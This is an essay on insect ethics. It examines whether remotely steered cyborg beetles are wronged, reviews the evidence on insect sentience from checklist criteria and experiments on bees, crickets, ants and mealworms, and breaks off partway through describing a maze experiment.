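# Can insects be wronged? Beetles, short lives and the claim to freedom

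## The argument that a remote-controlled beetle is not wronged

A cyborg insect is a live insect fitted with electronics that steer it by stimulating its muscles, sense organs or nerves. In *A Cyborg Insect Reveals a Function of a Muscle in Free Flight*, Vo-Doan, Dung and Sato (2022) mounted a wireless backpack of about 1.2 grams on flower beetles weighing 8 to 10 grams, ran fine wires from it into flight muscles, and released the beetles in an arena twelve metres long. An operator could then use a Wii controller to make a beetle brake, tilt and climb in mid-air.

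Other groups steer beetles on the ground. Fitzgerald, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Zoborg*, steered darkling beetles from the floor onto vertical walls within five seconds in 71% of attempts. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation of Terrestrial Cyborg Beetles*, used a computer to steer beetles along a winding path, and the beetles reached the end in 73% of trials. Engineers in this field usually give search and rescue as the purpose, since a beetle can get into rubble that a person or a larger robot cannot. Military agencies have also paid for some of the work on insects, and Salter (2015), in *Animals and War*, described it as "a return of animals to the battlefield".

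Salon (2025) asked whether people have the right to use insects for their own purposes, including military ones, if insects feel pain or have preferences. One common answer is that people do have this right, because an insect has so little to lose. A philosopher makes this argument in a blog post short enough to examine line by line.

### The charge and the reply

Michael LaBossiere, who teaches philosophy at Florida A&M University, first wrote about converted beetles in 2012. He returned to them in "The Ethics of Cyberbeetles", posted on his blog A Philosopher's View of the World on 5 September 2026. His example is an earlier backpack system by the engineers Maharbiz and Sato. Sato also co-authored the paper on the 2022 flight experiment.

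LaBossiere has two worries. The first is that modifying the animal might be wrong because it is unnatural. He points out that anyone who argues this needs an account of the natural that explains why such alterations are wrong, and he does not try to supply one. The second is that the electronics enslave the animal by taking control of it and depriving it of its own life. He thinks this is wrong on the face of it, whether the victim is a human or a beetle, because either loses "whatever freedom they possess".

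LaBossiere then gives what he calls the obvious reply, without adopting it. The reply is that the victims are "just beetles", whose lives are short and amount to little even when people leave them alone, so nobody wrongs them. They might even live better as tools than in the wild, because the owner of a valuable tool would feed and protect it. LaBossiere answers that the conquering cyborgs of science fiction could offer the same excuses for what they do to humans. He then raises a different worry, that steering beetles is a first step towards steering birds, dogs and finally people. That worry is about what may happen to others later and would stand even if no one had ever wronged a beetle, so it cannot help to decide whether anyone has.

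Among humans, "enslave" names something already known to be a grave wrong, so anyone who accepts it as a description of the beetle has more or less conceded that the beetle is wronged. "Control" is the safer word while the question is open.

### What the reply asserts

The reply takes up only a few lines, but it makes three claims, and they call for quite different kinds of evidence.

The phrase "just beetles" could mean that beetles feel nothing, that they feel but their feelings count for little, or only that people do not much mind what happens to them. Only the first two bear on whether a beetle is wronged. *Bugbots* (2020), a page from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, expected ethical concern about manipulating insects to be less intense than concern about other animals. That is probably right as a forecast of public opinion, but it is not evidence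 about beetles. Vo-Doan and colleagues, reporting work in Singapore, note that the national advisory committee on laboratory animals does not ask for ethics approval for work on invertebrates. This is not evidence about beetles either, since the rule may rest on a considered judgement about what insects can feel or on nobody having considered the matter.

The claim that beetles have little life conflates the length of a life with its quality. Length is easy to check. Vice's *Meet the Cyborg Beetles, Real Insects That Are Controlled Like Robots*, a report from Sato's laboratory, gives a natural lifespan of three to six months, and Le and colleagues give about three months for the darkling beetles they used. Quality is much harder to judge, since a three-month life might be rich or wretched for the animal living it. Vice also reports that beetles fitted with electronics can still survive for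 several months. If so, control may hardly shorten a beetle's life, but the objection was that someone else decides what the beetle does with that time.

The remaining claims are that the beetles get food and protection, and laboratories provide some evidence for both. Vo-Doan and colleagues kept each flower beetle in its own box at 25°C and gave it sugar jelly every three days. Le and colleagues housed about twenty darkling beetles to a compartment, supplied water, carrots and other vegetables weekly, and cleaned the housing every week. They anaesthetised the beetles before implanting the electrodes and again before removing them, and afterwards treated them like beetles that had never carried any. So the claims are true of at least some beetles in some laboratories. But LaBossiere has in mind searching a collapsed building for survivors and searching a city for enemy soldiers, where protection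 is only presumed. An operator there has a reason to protect a beetle as long as it is worth more than the task.

The claims are also hard to reconcile if "just beetles" means that beetles feel nothing. Captivity can give beetles a "better life" only if things can go better or worse for them. If a good life depends on how it feels, captivity can hardly improve the life of a beetle that feels nothing. A defender who argues from food and shelter should allow that beetles may have a welfare.

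### The two arguments, step by step

This gives two separate arguments, and both rely on the idea that these are only beetles. Neither is complete as people usually state it. Here is the lifespan argument with its missing step added.

1. A beetle has a short and meagre life, even in the wild.
2. (Hidden premise) To control a being is to wrong it only if that being has a good deal of life to lose.
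3. Therefore, to control a beetle is not to wrong it.

Step 1 is a matter for entomology and step 2 for ethics, so evidence for the first does not support the second. The argument needs the hidden premise to connect the charge, which was about freedom, to the reply, which is about lifespan. As written, the premise covers every being, including a human with a few weeks left to live. A defender can restrict it to beetles, but then the argument depends almost entirely on the words "just beetles" and little on how short their lives are.

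The provision argument is longer.

1. People feed and protect a beetle that they keep as a tool.
2. A beetle kept in this way lives better than it would in the wild.
3. (Hidden premise) Life in the wild is the right baseline.
4. (Hidden premise) Treatment that leaves a being better off than the baseline does not wrong it.
5. Therefore, to keep and steer a beetle is not to wrong it.

To decide whether a treatment benefits or harms an animal, one compares it with a baseline, the situation the animal would otherwise be in. Whether the wild is the right baseline depends on where the animals come from. Vo-Doan and colleagues imported their beetles from a supplier in Taiwan, and Le and colleagues reared theirs in colonies. For a beetle bred in captivity, life in the wild may never have been a possibility. One could equally compare it with another captive beetle that gets the same jelly but no backpack,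 and by that comparison the electrodes seem simply to harm it.

Either argument, if it worked, would be enough to show that the beetle is not wronged, so a critic has to refute both. The second hidden premise of the provision argument is the more interesting one to challenge, and challenging it requires some vocabulary.

### Feeling, harm and wrong

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, and it can occur without any felt pain. A person who touches a hot pan starts to pull their hand away before feeling pain, because the withdrawal is a reflex that runs through the spinal cord. Similarly, a beetle that jerks away from a needle shows nociception, but the jerk alone doesn't show that it is sentient. In their engineering work, Le and colleagues say that they used anaesthetic regardless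 of the continuing debate about whether beetles can feel pain.

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Nearly everyone thinks that a dog is a moral patient and a vase is not, although smashing the vase may wrong its owner. Many philosophers think that sentience makes the difference. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on moral standing, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) observe that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that insects are sentient. If insects are sentient, and if moral standing depends on sentience, then dismissing the animals as "just beetles" requires an argument.

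A claim is something others owe an individual, such as not hurting or controlling it. An individual can have an interest in something without having a claim to it. A baker, for example, benefits from the neighbours' custom, but they do the baker no injustice by buying their bread elsewhere. So to show that controlling a beetle wrongs it, one must show both that it would be better off uncontrolled and that people owe it that freedom.

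An individual is harmed when it is made worse off relative to some stated comparison. It is wronged when someone breaches a duty owed to it, whether or not it ends up worse off. People often blur the two because they so often occur together, but either can occur alone. Suppose a careful driver with no history of illness has a stroke at the wheel, and the car breaks a pedestrian's leg. The pedestrian is seriously harmed, but nobody has breached a duty. An earlier post on A Philosopher's View of the World (2026) gives an even simpler case, a piece of glass that can cut your foot but cannot wrong you.

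Among humans, the premise that a benefit rules out a wrong is false. Suppose a neighbour secretly copies a woman's key, lets himself into her house while she is at work, sits in her armchair for an hour and leaves everything as he found it. She never learns of it and is no worse off, but he has still wronged her, because it was for her to decide who comes in. If he also waters her plants and mends a dripping tap, she ends up better off, but it is still a trespass.

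The lesson applies much less clearly to beetles. The trespass is a wrong because the woman has a say over her own house and would very likely have refused if anyone had asked. A beetle may not have a say over anything in that sense. If it doesn't, people might be able to wrong it only by harming it, and the provision argument would regain some force. The example therefore refutes the general premise but leaves open a narrower one about simpler animals.

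The engineers' best case for using the beetles is saving lives. *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, a philosophical paper on rights, points out that someone who shoots an innocent bystander in the leg to save a million people still infringes her right not to be shot. If the person shot is instead an attacker, and the shot is the only way to stop a wrongful killing, the justification shows that the shot does not wrong the attacker. A beetle sent into rubble resembles the bystander, because it has done nothing to bring the treatment on itself. Saving the survivors may justify sending the beetle, but that justification does not show that the beetle had no claim.

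### The questions in order

The order in which a judge takes the questions matters, because a firm answer early on can make the later ones idle.

1. Do insects feel anything? If they do not, then on any view that ties moral standing to sentience there is no one there to wrong. The defence would succeed, though for a reason that neither argument gives. Only those who grant moral standing to living things without feeling would have any cause to read on.

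2. Do beetles in particular feel? Findings about bees or flies may not carry over to them. A "no" here would clear the steering of beetles and leave cyborg cockroaches and locusts to be judged separately. "Nobody knows" is a different answer from "no", and it calls for a rule about how to act in doubt.

3. Is a beetle the kind of being to which people can owe something? If it is not, its pain could still be a bad thing that people have reason to prevent, but no individual beetle could be wronged, and the charge of enslavement would lapse.

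4. Does a beetle have a stake in freedom? If it has none, control as such takes nothing from it that it could have a claim to. Any complaint left over would be about pain or injury, from the wires, the surgery or the load.

5. Does a short life remove the claim? From this point on a "no" tells against the defence. Here it would sink the lifespan argument and leave the provision argument standing.

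6. Do food and protection remove it? If they do not, the provision argument goes too, and whoever steers the beetle wrongs it. The practice might still be justified, as shooting the bystander was, but its defenders would then have to show that what it achieves is worth the wrong.

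## Testing whether insects feel pain

Nobody can observe another creature's feelings. The most direct evidence of pain is a description from the one who feels it, which insects cannot give. Researchers therefore have to reason from bodies and behaviour, and each sign taken alone can be explained without any feeling. A jerk away from heat may be only nociception, and an insect that avoids the same spot the next day may have learned to do so without ever feeling pain. Overgaard (2021) writes in *Insect Consciousness* that no available empirical method can answer the question of consciousness in other species.

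Researchers often respond by looking for many signs of pain at once. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, explain the reasoning. A test is worth trying if passing it would plausibly count as some evidence of pain. No single test will be conclusive, but the results of many may form a pattern that can make it reasonable to be more or less confident that an animal feels pain. A written checklist also makes it harder to demand stronger evidence for insects after seeing the results, because researchers choose the questions beforehand and ask the same ones about every animal.

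### Eight criteria and a threshold

In 2021 Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and four colleagues published such a checklist in a review of octopuses, crabs and their relatives. They adapted it from an older list for vertebrates, which required that opioids dampen an animal's response to harm. Birch and his colleagues accept any chemical that does this, so an animal does not lose a point for using a different one.

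*Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) sets out the eight criteria, four of which concern the nervous system.

1. The animal has nociceptors, neurons that respond specifically to harmful stimuli. Even Adamo (2019), in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?*, who thinks insect pain unlikely, grants that insects have them all over the body wall.
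2. It has brain regions that combine information from several senses. Insects have two prominent ones, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, which serve navigation, learning and memory.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions. An electric shock to a fruit fly's body, for instance, activates neurons in both.
4. Chemicals that act on the nervous system, whether the animal's own or a drug, change how it responds to harm. Crickets respond less to injury after a dose of morphine, according to Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*.

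The other four concern behaviour.

5. The animal trades harm off against reward. Hermit crabs put up with a stronger electric shock before they leave a shell if the shell is a good one.
6. It protects an injured part of its body in a flexible way, as a dog does when it licks a cut paw.
7. It learns to link a harmful stimulus with something neutral. Honeybees learn to avoid a smell that has come with something harmful.
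8. When injured, it seeks out painkillers or anaesthetics. An animal would pass if, after an injury, it came to prefer the chamber where it had received an anaesthetic.

Reviewers then judge how confident they are that a group of animals meets each criterion. High confidence means they are convinced, although some room for reasonable doubt remains. High or very high confidence that a group meets any five of the eight criteria counts as "strong evidence" of sentience under the framework.

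As Fischer and colleagues explain, that phrase means that the evidence is good enough to make ignoring the possibility that the animals feel reckless. The evidence need not rule out other explanations, or even make it more likely than not that they feel. People put up with a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off for burnt toast, because an alarm that never did so would also miss some fires. The threshold's designers likewise accept that it will include some animals that feel nothing, so that it misses fewer animals that do feel.

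The count is crude. It gives all eight criteria the same weight, although seeking a painkiller when injured seems far stronger evidence of pain than merely having nociceptors. The criteria also overlap. An animal can hardly meet the third without meeting the first two, so a single well-mapped nerve pathway can add three points. Fischer and colleagues recognise both problems and suggest, for example, giving two points for seeking painkillers and one for learning, and only a fraction of the points where the evidence is weak.

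### What the insects scored

In *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) applied the checklist to six orders of insects, which are large groups such as flies or beetles. Adults in two orders, flies and mosquitoes in one and cockroaches and termites in the other, met six criteria. Both orders met all four neural criteria and showed associative learning. The sixth criterion was trade-offs for flies and self-protection for cockroaches. Bees, wasps and ants met four. The orders that contain moths and crickets met three or four, which the reviewers call "substantial" evidence. Beetles met fewer criteria.

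A low score does not mean that an order failed the tests. Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but they did find large gaps in the research. The scores therefore partly reflect how much scientists have studied each order. Each score also covers very different animals. Most species in the order of bees, wasps and ants are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps, but most of the evidence for that order comes from fairly large social bees and wasps.

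No order has clearly met the eighth criterion. Fischer and colleagues mention a single study with a negative result, on an insect in the same order as bees. If an injured insect did learn to dose itself with a painkiller, scepticism about insect pain would be much harder to defend, but unfortunately few people have looked for this behaviour.

### Experiments on bees and crickets

One of the bees' four points is for trade-offs. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let 41 foraging bumblebees, one at a time, into an arena with four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group, and coloured squares distinguished the two pairs. The bees first fed with all the feeders at room temperature. The researchers then heated the two feeders that always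 held the 40% solution to 55 °C.

When all four feeders held 40% sugar, so that bees gained nothing by enduring the heat, heating two of them cut the share of feeds taken there from about 50% to 30%. But the weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more the bees fed at the hot ones. A fixed reflex could hardly produce this pattern, because the same heat had different effects depending on the sugar available elsewhere.

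The bees also seem to have decided where to feed before they arrived. A bee has to taste an unscented sugar solution to know how strong it is. On their first trip, the bees landed without feeding an average of 2.45 times, but by the last trip this had fallen to 1.09. They had learned what the colours or positions meant and were choosing from memory, which requires a brain.

The statistics are less impressive than the design. If heat did not affect how the bees responded to the sugar in the other feeders, chance alone would produce a result this large about one time in 25. Brown and Birch mention a follow-up in which bees landed in the same pattern at empty feeders, but it included only ten bees. They also warn that some findings in this field have not been extensively replicated.

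A more basic problem is that a very simple circuit can produce behaviour that looks like weighing a risk against a reward. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* will cross a damaging barrier of copper or fructose to reach a smell that usually means food. It is more likely to cross when the smell is strong, the barrier is weak or it has not eaten for a few hours. In some cases, three of its 302 neurons are enough to make the decision, two that sense the chemicals and one that receives their signals.

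Brown and Birch reply that the mechanism behind a trade-off matters. As far as anyone can tell, the worm simply adds up attractive and repellent signals. Bees remember which colours and places go with which outcomes, which suggests that they represent something about the world. Even so, Brown and Birch list seven ways an animal might make a trade-off, and three of them involve no feeling. A bee might, for example, form habits from a reward signal in its brain that it never feels. It is also unclear why pain would help with trade-offs at all, since people who have just stubbed a toe tend to think less clearly about their options. Brown and Birch seem right to conclude that the bee experiment provides some evidence of sentience but is far from conclusive.

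The next experiment tested an old claim that insects do not look after their injuries. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* that nobody had properly measured this. They touched one antenna of some bees with a soldering iron at 65 °C, touched others with the same iron unheated, and left a third group untouched. They then filmed each of the 82 bees for 25 minutes.

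In the first two minutes, bees in the hot-iron group groomed the touched antenna for 6.65 seconds on average and the other antenna for 0.75 seconds. After the cold iron, the figures were 1.19 and 0.55 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over the whole 25 minutes, bees groomed a touched antenna for about 18 seconds and an untouched one for about 2, whether the iron had been hot or cold. The evidence of self-protection therefore rests entirely on the first two minutes. But the researchers corrected for checking many time windows, and grooming for a few minutes after an injury fits what others have seen in crabs and prawns.

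This might be a reflex. In old experiments on frogs and dogs with severed spinal cords, the animals' legs still moved towards the place where the experimenter had hurt them. Gibbons and colleagues answer that those movements were only roughly aimed, and that the nerves of a bee's antenna run directly into its brain, which makes a reflex like the frog's an unlikely explanation. We still don't know whether the brain's processing involves any feeling. By their count, though, the result meant that bees met a fifth criterion, which took them over the threshold.

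Manzi and colleagues improved on this design in a study of house crickets, published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* in May 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?* describes the procedure. The researchers bought 80 crickets from a pet supplier, half male and half female, and put each one through three conditions in random order. In one, they held a soldering iron at 65 °C against a single antenna for five seconds. In another the iron was cold, and in the third they handled the cricket without the iron. This let them compare each cricket's behavior across conditions. The observers who scored the ten-minute films did not know which treatment they were watching.

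Crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the affected antenna after the hot iron as after handling alone, and they groomed it for about four times as long. After the other treatments they groomed both antennae about equally, so general agitation is a poor explanation. The grooming also tapered off over several minutes, according to Down To Earth, whereas a reflex would normally end at once. The abstract of the preprint, *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, reports that neither the crickets' sex nor a more stressful environment changed the result. Taylor (2025) had reported similar grooming in a second cricket species on a poster the year before. Crickets and their relatives had met only three or four criteria in 2022, so one more brings them to the threshold or just short of it.

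Sentience includes pleasure as well as pain, but there has been much less work on whether insects enjoy anything. In July 2026 Zhou and colleagues reported how bumblebees from 18 colonies reacted to drops of plain, sweet, salty and bitter water. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Seem to ‘Lick Their Lips’ After Sweet Treats*, slow-motion video showed that the bees kept sliding their tongues in and out after something sweet, but shook their heads, wiped their mouths and backed away after something bitter or salty.

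To test whether bees automatically lick after sugar and wipe after salt, the researchers briefly warmed some bees to 40 °C, which dehydrated them. Barron (2026), who took part in the study, reports in *Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives* that these bees drank the salty water and then made the tongue movements that usually follow sugar. The reaction therefore depended on what the bee needed as well as on what it tasted.

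The team also tried to separate wanting from liking, which can occur independently in mammals. A smoker may crave a cigarette and hardly enjoy it. Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make ‘Yum’ And ‘Eww’ Faces, Study Finds* (2026) reports that dopamine and octopamine made the bees keener to feed but did not change their tongue movements, while anandamide, a chemical related to the active ingredient of cannabis, increased the movements. Barron found that anandamide did not make the bees more reactive to sugar. This resemblance to mammals is quite specific, which makes it harder to dismiss than a general one. But a bee could have a system that rates food by its current needs without enjoying the food, and Barron says the study does not establish that bees feel liking or disliking.

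### Insects that carry on regardless

For decades, people who denied that insects feel pain relied mostly on *Do insects feel pain?* (Eisemann, Jorgensen and Merritt, 1984). Rowe, in *The Era Beyond Eisemann et al. (1984)*, says it became the primary evidence for their view. In the central passage, quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Which Stimuli Are Painful to Invertebrates?*, Eisemann and colleagues wrote that they knew of no insect that limped after a leg injury or stopped feeding because of a wound to the abdomen. They described an insect with a crushed foot that kept pressing it to the ground as hard as before, and a locust that kept eating while a mantis ate it.

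Adamo, a neuroscientist at Dalhousie University in Canada, has seen injured cockroaches eat their own internal organs, and another researcher has reported the same of Mormon crickets. The insects seem to respond to the protein, even when they are not short of food. It is hard to imagine a mammal in pain doing this.

These observations are evidence, but they support weaker conclusions than people have drawn from them. Soldiers sometimes notice a serious wound only after the fighting stops, and nobody infers that soldiers feel no pain. Such examples are also easy to cherry-pick. In Asterisk's *The case for insect consciousness*, Bob Fischer, who used to argue against insect pain more often than for it, complains that people emphasize male mantises that mate while being eaten and ignore how often the males fight.

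The general claim has turned out to be false. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, burned one foot of each of 30 black garden ants and gave another 30 a sham treatment, using anaesthetic for both groups. Twenty minutes later, 43% of the burned ants were limping, compared with one ant in the sham group. After a day, 20% of the burned ants still limped, but the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

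In the main part of their study, Vorjans and colleagues looked for lasting sensitivity, the kind that makes a warm shower unpleasant on sunburn. They put ants on a plate that slowly warmed up. Four days after the injury, ants with part of a leg amputated sped up at 36 °C, while uninjured ants did so at 38 °C. Burned ants sped up only at 40 °C, the opposite of what one would expect if they were more sensitive. On another measure, the share of time spent moving, both injured groups responded at a lower temperature than uninjured ants. The results are mixed, perhaps partly because a burned foot slows an ant down. But they do show that an injury can change an insect's behaviour for days, even though some insects carry on as normal after some injuries.

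### Arguments from the brain

In 2016, Barron, who later worked on the taste experiment, and the philosopher Colin Klein tried to use anatomy to avoid having to interpret behaviour. Birch (2022) summarises their approach in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. They started from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory that the basis of human consciousness lies in the midbrain, which is much older in evolutionary terms than the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Merker thinks the midbrain can support conscious experience even without a cortex, largely because one part of it, the superior colliculus, helps to combine information from the senses.

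Barron and Klein then argued that the central complex of an insect has the same function as the vertebrate midbrain. It draws on several senses to build a model of the moving animal in its surroundings, and it sends that model to the systems that control movement. They reasoned that if the midbrain is enough for consciousness in vertebrates, the central complex should be enough in insects.

Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, dispute the premise that the midbrain can support experience without the cortex. Removing the superior colliculus, part of the midbrain, only modestly impairs visual awareness in rodents and primates, whereas damage to the visual cortex can blind a person. Merker had pointed to children born without most of their cortex who still respond to their surroundings. Key and colleagues reply that these children often have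 some cortex left, and that people can make many such responses without being conscious.

If these objections hold, Barron and Klein lose their main support, although insects might still be conscious for some other reason. Even if the argument succeeds, it isn't enough to judge the beetle case, because an insect could have some kind of visual experience of its surroundings without anything ever feeling good or bad to it. Brown and Birch note that some people hold this view of insects, but they think the evidence on trade-offs is hard to reconcile with it.

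Key and colleagues also argue that a brain must be aware of its own processing to feel anything, and that this awareness comes from layered circuits that predict what its sensory systems will do next. They looked for the necessary connections in the wiring of the fruit fly's brain and did not find them. They conclude that fruit flies, and insects with similar brains, cannot feel pain.

The conclusion depends on a theory of consciousness, and no such theory is generally accepted. Many scientists once thought that only animals with a neocortex could be conscious, which would have ruled out birds. Most abandoned that view when they learned that a differently built part of the bird brain seems to perform the same functions. Key and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be deficient and say that they cannot prove that insects lack experience. They are mainly arguing against people who think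 the evidence is already good enough to reject the default view that insects feel nothing. That default is a reasonable starting point for a scientist deciding what to assert, but it is less obviously right for somebody deciding whether to hurt an animal.

Adamo relies less on any one theory. She draws on studies of patients with electrodes in their brains, who moved a muscle as soon as they felt a painful laser pulse. Some brain areas that process harm responded more than a tenth of a second before the earliest of these movements, which suggests that they responded before the patients felt anything. Pain seems to arise only when a wider network also becomes active and combines the signal with emotion and memory.

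Adamo argues that insects have the early stage but lack the network. The mushroom bodies and the central complex both receive signals about harm, but the relevant parts are not directly connected, and neither region has much output. A honeybee's mushroom bodies can contain 170,000 neurons, of which only a few hundred carry signals elsewhere. Adamo allows that a simpler circuit might produce modest pain, but she thinks this is also unlikely, because even modest pain would take extra neurons and it is unclear what an insect would gain from them. In a plain-language summary, Adamo (2019) adds that any pain insects have would probably lack distress and sadness.

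This seems to be the best scientific case against insect pain, because it explains why clever behaviour need not come with feeling and identifies the structure that insects lack. But it relies on knowledge of the insect brain that has large gaps. Adamo says that scientists understand very little about the superior protocerebrum, a region with strong links to both centres, and that it may play a larger part than people now appreciate. She concludes that insects are unlikely to feel pain, but she does not rule it out.

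### Passing the tests without feeling

Another objection to the checklist is that some systems almost everyone regards as unconscious meet several of its criteria. The standard examples are spinal cords cut off from the brain, plants and single-celled organisms, unconscious people, and mammals or birds whose upper brain a surgeon has removed. Philosophers and scientists call them SPUDs (the D stands for "decerebrate"). If one of these systems passes a test, passing that test cannot prove that a system feels anything.

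Fischer and colleagues report that unconscious people meet all four neural criteria. Rats without an upper brain can protect an injury flexibly, and cats without one can manage some simple associative learning, which adds two more criteria. Cockroaches were credited with "strong evidence" in 2022 for meeting the same six. Adamo describes a cockroach leg, attached to a cluster of about a thousand neurons, that showed something like learned helplessness, the state in which an animal stops trying to escape shocks that it could now avoid. Psychologists have used learned helplessness in dogs as a model of depression. Adamo observes that either a cockroach's leg can be depressed or an insect can show this behaviour without any psychological experience.

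So meeting five of the criteria, or even all six, does not prove that an insect feels pain. The objection is weaker against the list as a whole, because none of these examples meets all six criteria, and a pattern across many tests can be informative even when each test alone is not. Unconscious people meet the neural criteria because they have the nervous system needed for pain, and many of them will feel pain when they wake up. Trade-offs are among the criteria that flies and bees meet, and no one has tested whether people can make them just as well without consciousness.

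Fischer and colleagues accept that these systems pass several of the tests. They reply that the checklist is for people who have to decide how to treat an animal before anyone has settled whether it feels, and that the objection would matter if the checklist were meant to settle that question. For these people, they argue, requiring proof would mean ignoring a great deal of possible suffering in the meantime.

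### The comparison with birds

Fischer, Gottlieb, Schnell and Barrett defend drawing the line at five by looking at the history of legal protection for birds. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals in general, including some birds. Fischer and colleagues scored what scientists knew about birds in 1969 on the same checklist and found that birds met three of the eight criteria. Researchers had identified brain regions that combine information, and they had evidence, mostly from pigeons, that drugs changed the birds' responses and that the birds learned to avoid harm. But the evidence for nociceptors was uncertain, and nobody had tested for trade-offs, care of injuries or a preference for painkillers.

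Assessed as a class, as birds were, insects now meet seven criteria. Flies and cockroaches, assessed as separate orders, each meet six. The evidence for the six orders that reviewers examined in 2022 comes from more than 250 papers. The argument is that anyone who thinks people were right to be cautious about birds on the evidence of 1969 should be cautious about insects on the better evidence available today.

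One objection is that people already had good reason to suspect that birds feel before any laboratory tests, so they needed less experimental evidence. Fischer and colleagues answer that this suspicion was much weaker then than it is now. Behaviourism, which discouraged talk of animal minds, was still influential in psychology, and many people thought that consciousness required a neocortex or language. This describes the scientists of the time fairly, but it is a less convincing reply to someone today, who approves of the decision partly because birds are vertebrates like us and because later research supported it.

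The score of seven is also difficult to interpret because it pools evidence for a whole class, so one insect can supply a point for trade-offs and a quite different insect a point for self-protection. The score for birds pools evidence in the same way, so the comparison is even-handed. But there are about 11,000 species of bird, while Vorjans and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 5.5 million species of insect, so a score for the whole class is weaker evidence about a particular insect than about a particular bird.

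Even so, Fischer and colleagues think the evidence justifies some moral caution towards many insects. This is a weaker demand than legal protection because ignoring it carries no legal penalty. They also point out that a person can think insect pain is improbable and still treat insects carefully, as Adamo does in her own laboratory.

### What scientists have signed

Scientists' public statements have moved in the same direction. The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness of 2012 recognised consciousness in mammals and birds and allowed for it in octopuses, as *Phenomenal interface theory* recounts. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of 2024, which nearly 600 academics have signed, went further and named insects among the animals for which consciousness is a realistic possibility. The declaration calls it "irresponsible" to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect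 an animal.

On 26 November 2026, Veit (2026) published the full text of the most recent statement, an open letter to British ministers, in *Breaking News*. Its 126 signatories cite the New York Declaration and ask the government to set up a clear process for deciding when new evidence of sentience should lead to a formal review. They say that evidence about some insects has made this more urgent, but they do not say that insects are sentient.

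Signatures are not evidence about insects, and "realistic possibility" is a deliberately modest phrase. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), who are sympathetic to the idea of insect minds, concede in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* that there can still be "no formal certainty" on the matter. But sceptics and sympathisers disagree mainly about how likely insect pain is, and hardly any claim to know that it does not exist. Someone who defends steering beetles by saying that insects feel nothing is claiming to know more than Adamo or Key does.

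## What is known about beetles, and how to act on it

Beetles are the largest group of insects, but researchers who study insect pain have worked mostly with bees, flies, ants, cockroaches and crickets. In the 2022 review by Gibbons and colleagues, adult beetles met only two of the eight criteria, the lowest score of the six orders. *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence* (Gibbons, Crump and Chittka, 2022), a version of the review for general readers, explains that very few studies of insect pain have looked at beetles.

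The two criteria, nociceptors and brain regions that combine information from several senses, are both anatomical. Barrett, who studies insect physiology and wrote the review with Chittka and colleagues, notes beneath an online summary of it that both features occur across all the insect orders. By the review's standard, nobody has yet shown that a beetle's nociceptors connect to those brain regions, that a drug dulls its response to harm, or that it behaves in any of the four ways on the list.

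### What a score of two means

For each order and each criterion, the reviewers chose one of five levels of confidence. They chose "very high" when the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt and "high" when some room remained. Only these two levels earned a point. They chose "medium" when they had concerns about the quality of the evidence, "low" when there was little evidence or it was flawed, and "very low" when it was seriously inadequate or did not exist.

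These levels rate how sure the reviewers are that they can tell whether an animal meets a criterion, not how likely the animal is to feel pain. Barrett explains this with an imaginary order of rocks. If excellent studies showed that rocks fail all eight criteria, the reviewers would have very high confidence on every criterion, and the rocks would score zero. Beetles, by contrast, missed their six points because the evidence was too thin to settle the matter either way.

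No beetle has failed a criterion the way the roundworm *C. elegans* has in Barrett's example. On one philosopher's analysis, the worm has no brain region that combines the senses in the required way. Scientists have mapped every connection in its nervous system, so a lack of research can't explain this result.

Nobody yet knows whether beetles feel, and they may never meet the criteria for which evidence is missing. Barrett said that for most combinations of order and criterion there is too little data to support a prediction, and strongly disagreed with one reader's suggestion that the reviewers must expect every insect to pass every test eventually. Bees met a fifth criterion as soon as somebody filmed them grooming a burned antenna, and a beetle might or might not do the same.

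### The mealworms and the lemon juice

The most informative beetle experiment was published after the review and used mealworms, the larvae of *Tenebrio molitor*. This species belongs to the same family as the darkling beetles that engineers have steered up walls and along winding paths. In *Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae*, Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2024) tested whether mealworms act in order to get something or merely repeat actions that were rewarded before.

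They borrowed a test from research on rats. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the rat dislike that food. If the rat has been pressing out of habit, it should keep pressing, because pressing has never led to anything bad. If it has been pressing to get the food, it should stop.

The mealworm experiment used a Y-shaped maze instead of a lever. The researchers kept the larvae without food for two days, then trained 27 of them by giving each one 30 seconds with a slice of apple whenever it reached the end of one branch. The two branches were identical, and the apple was out of sight behind a door. When the larvae first had a free choice, they took the apple branch 60% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. By the end of the day, all 27 were taking it in at least four trials out of five. Twenty still did so the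 next day, and the researchers split them into two groups of ten.

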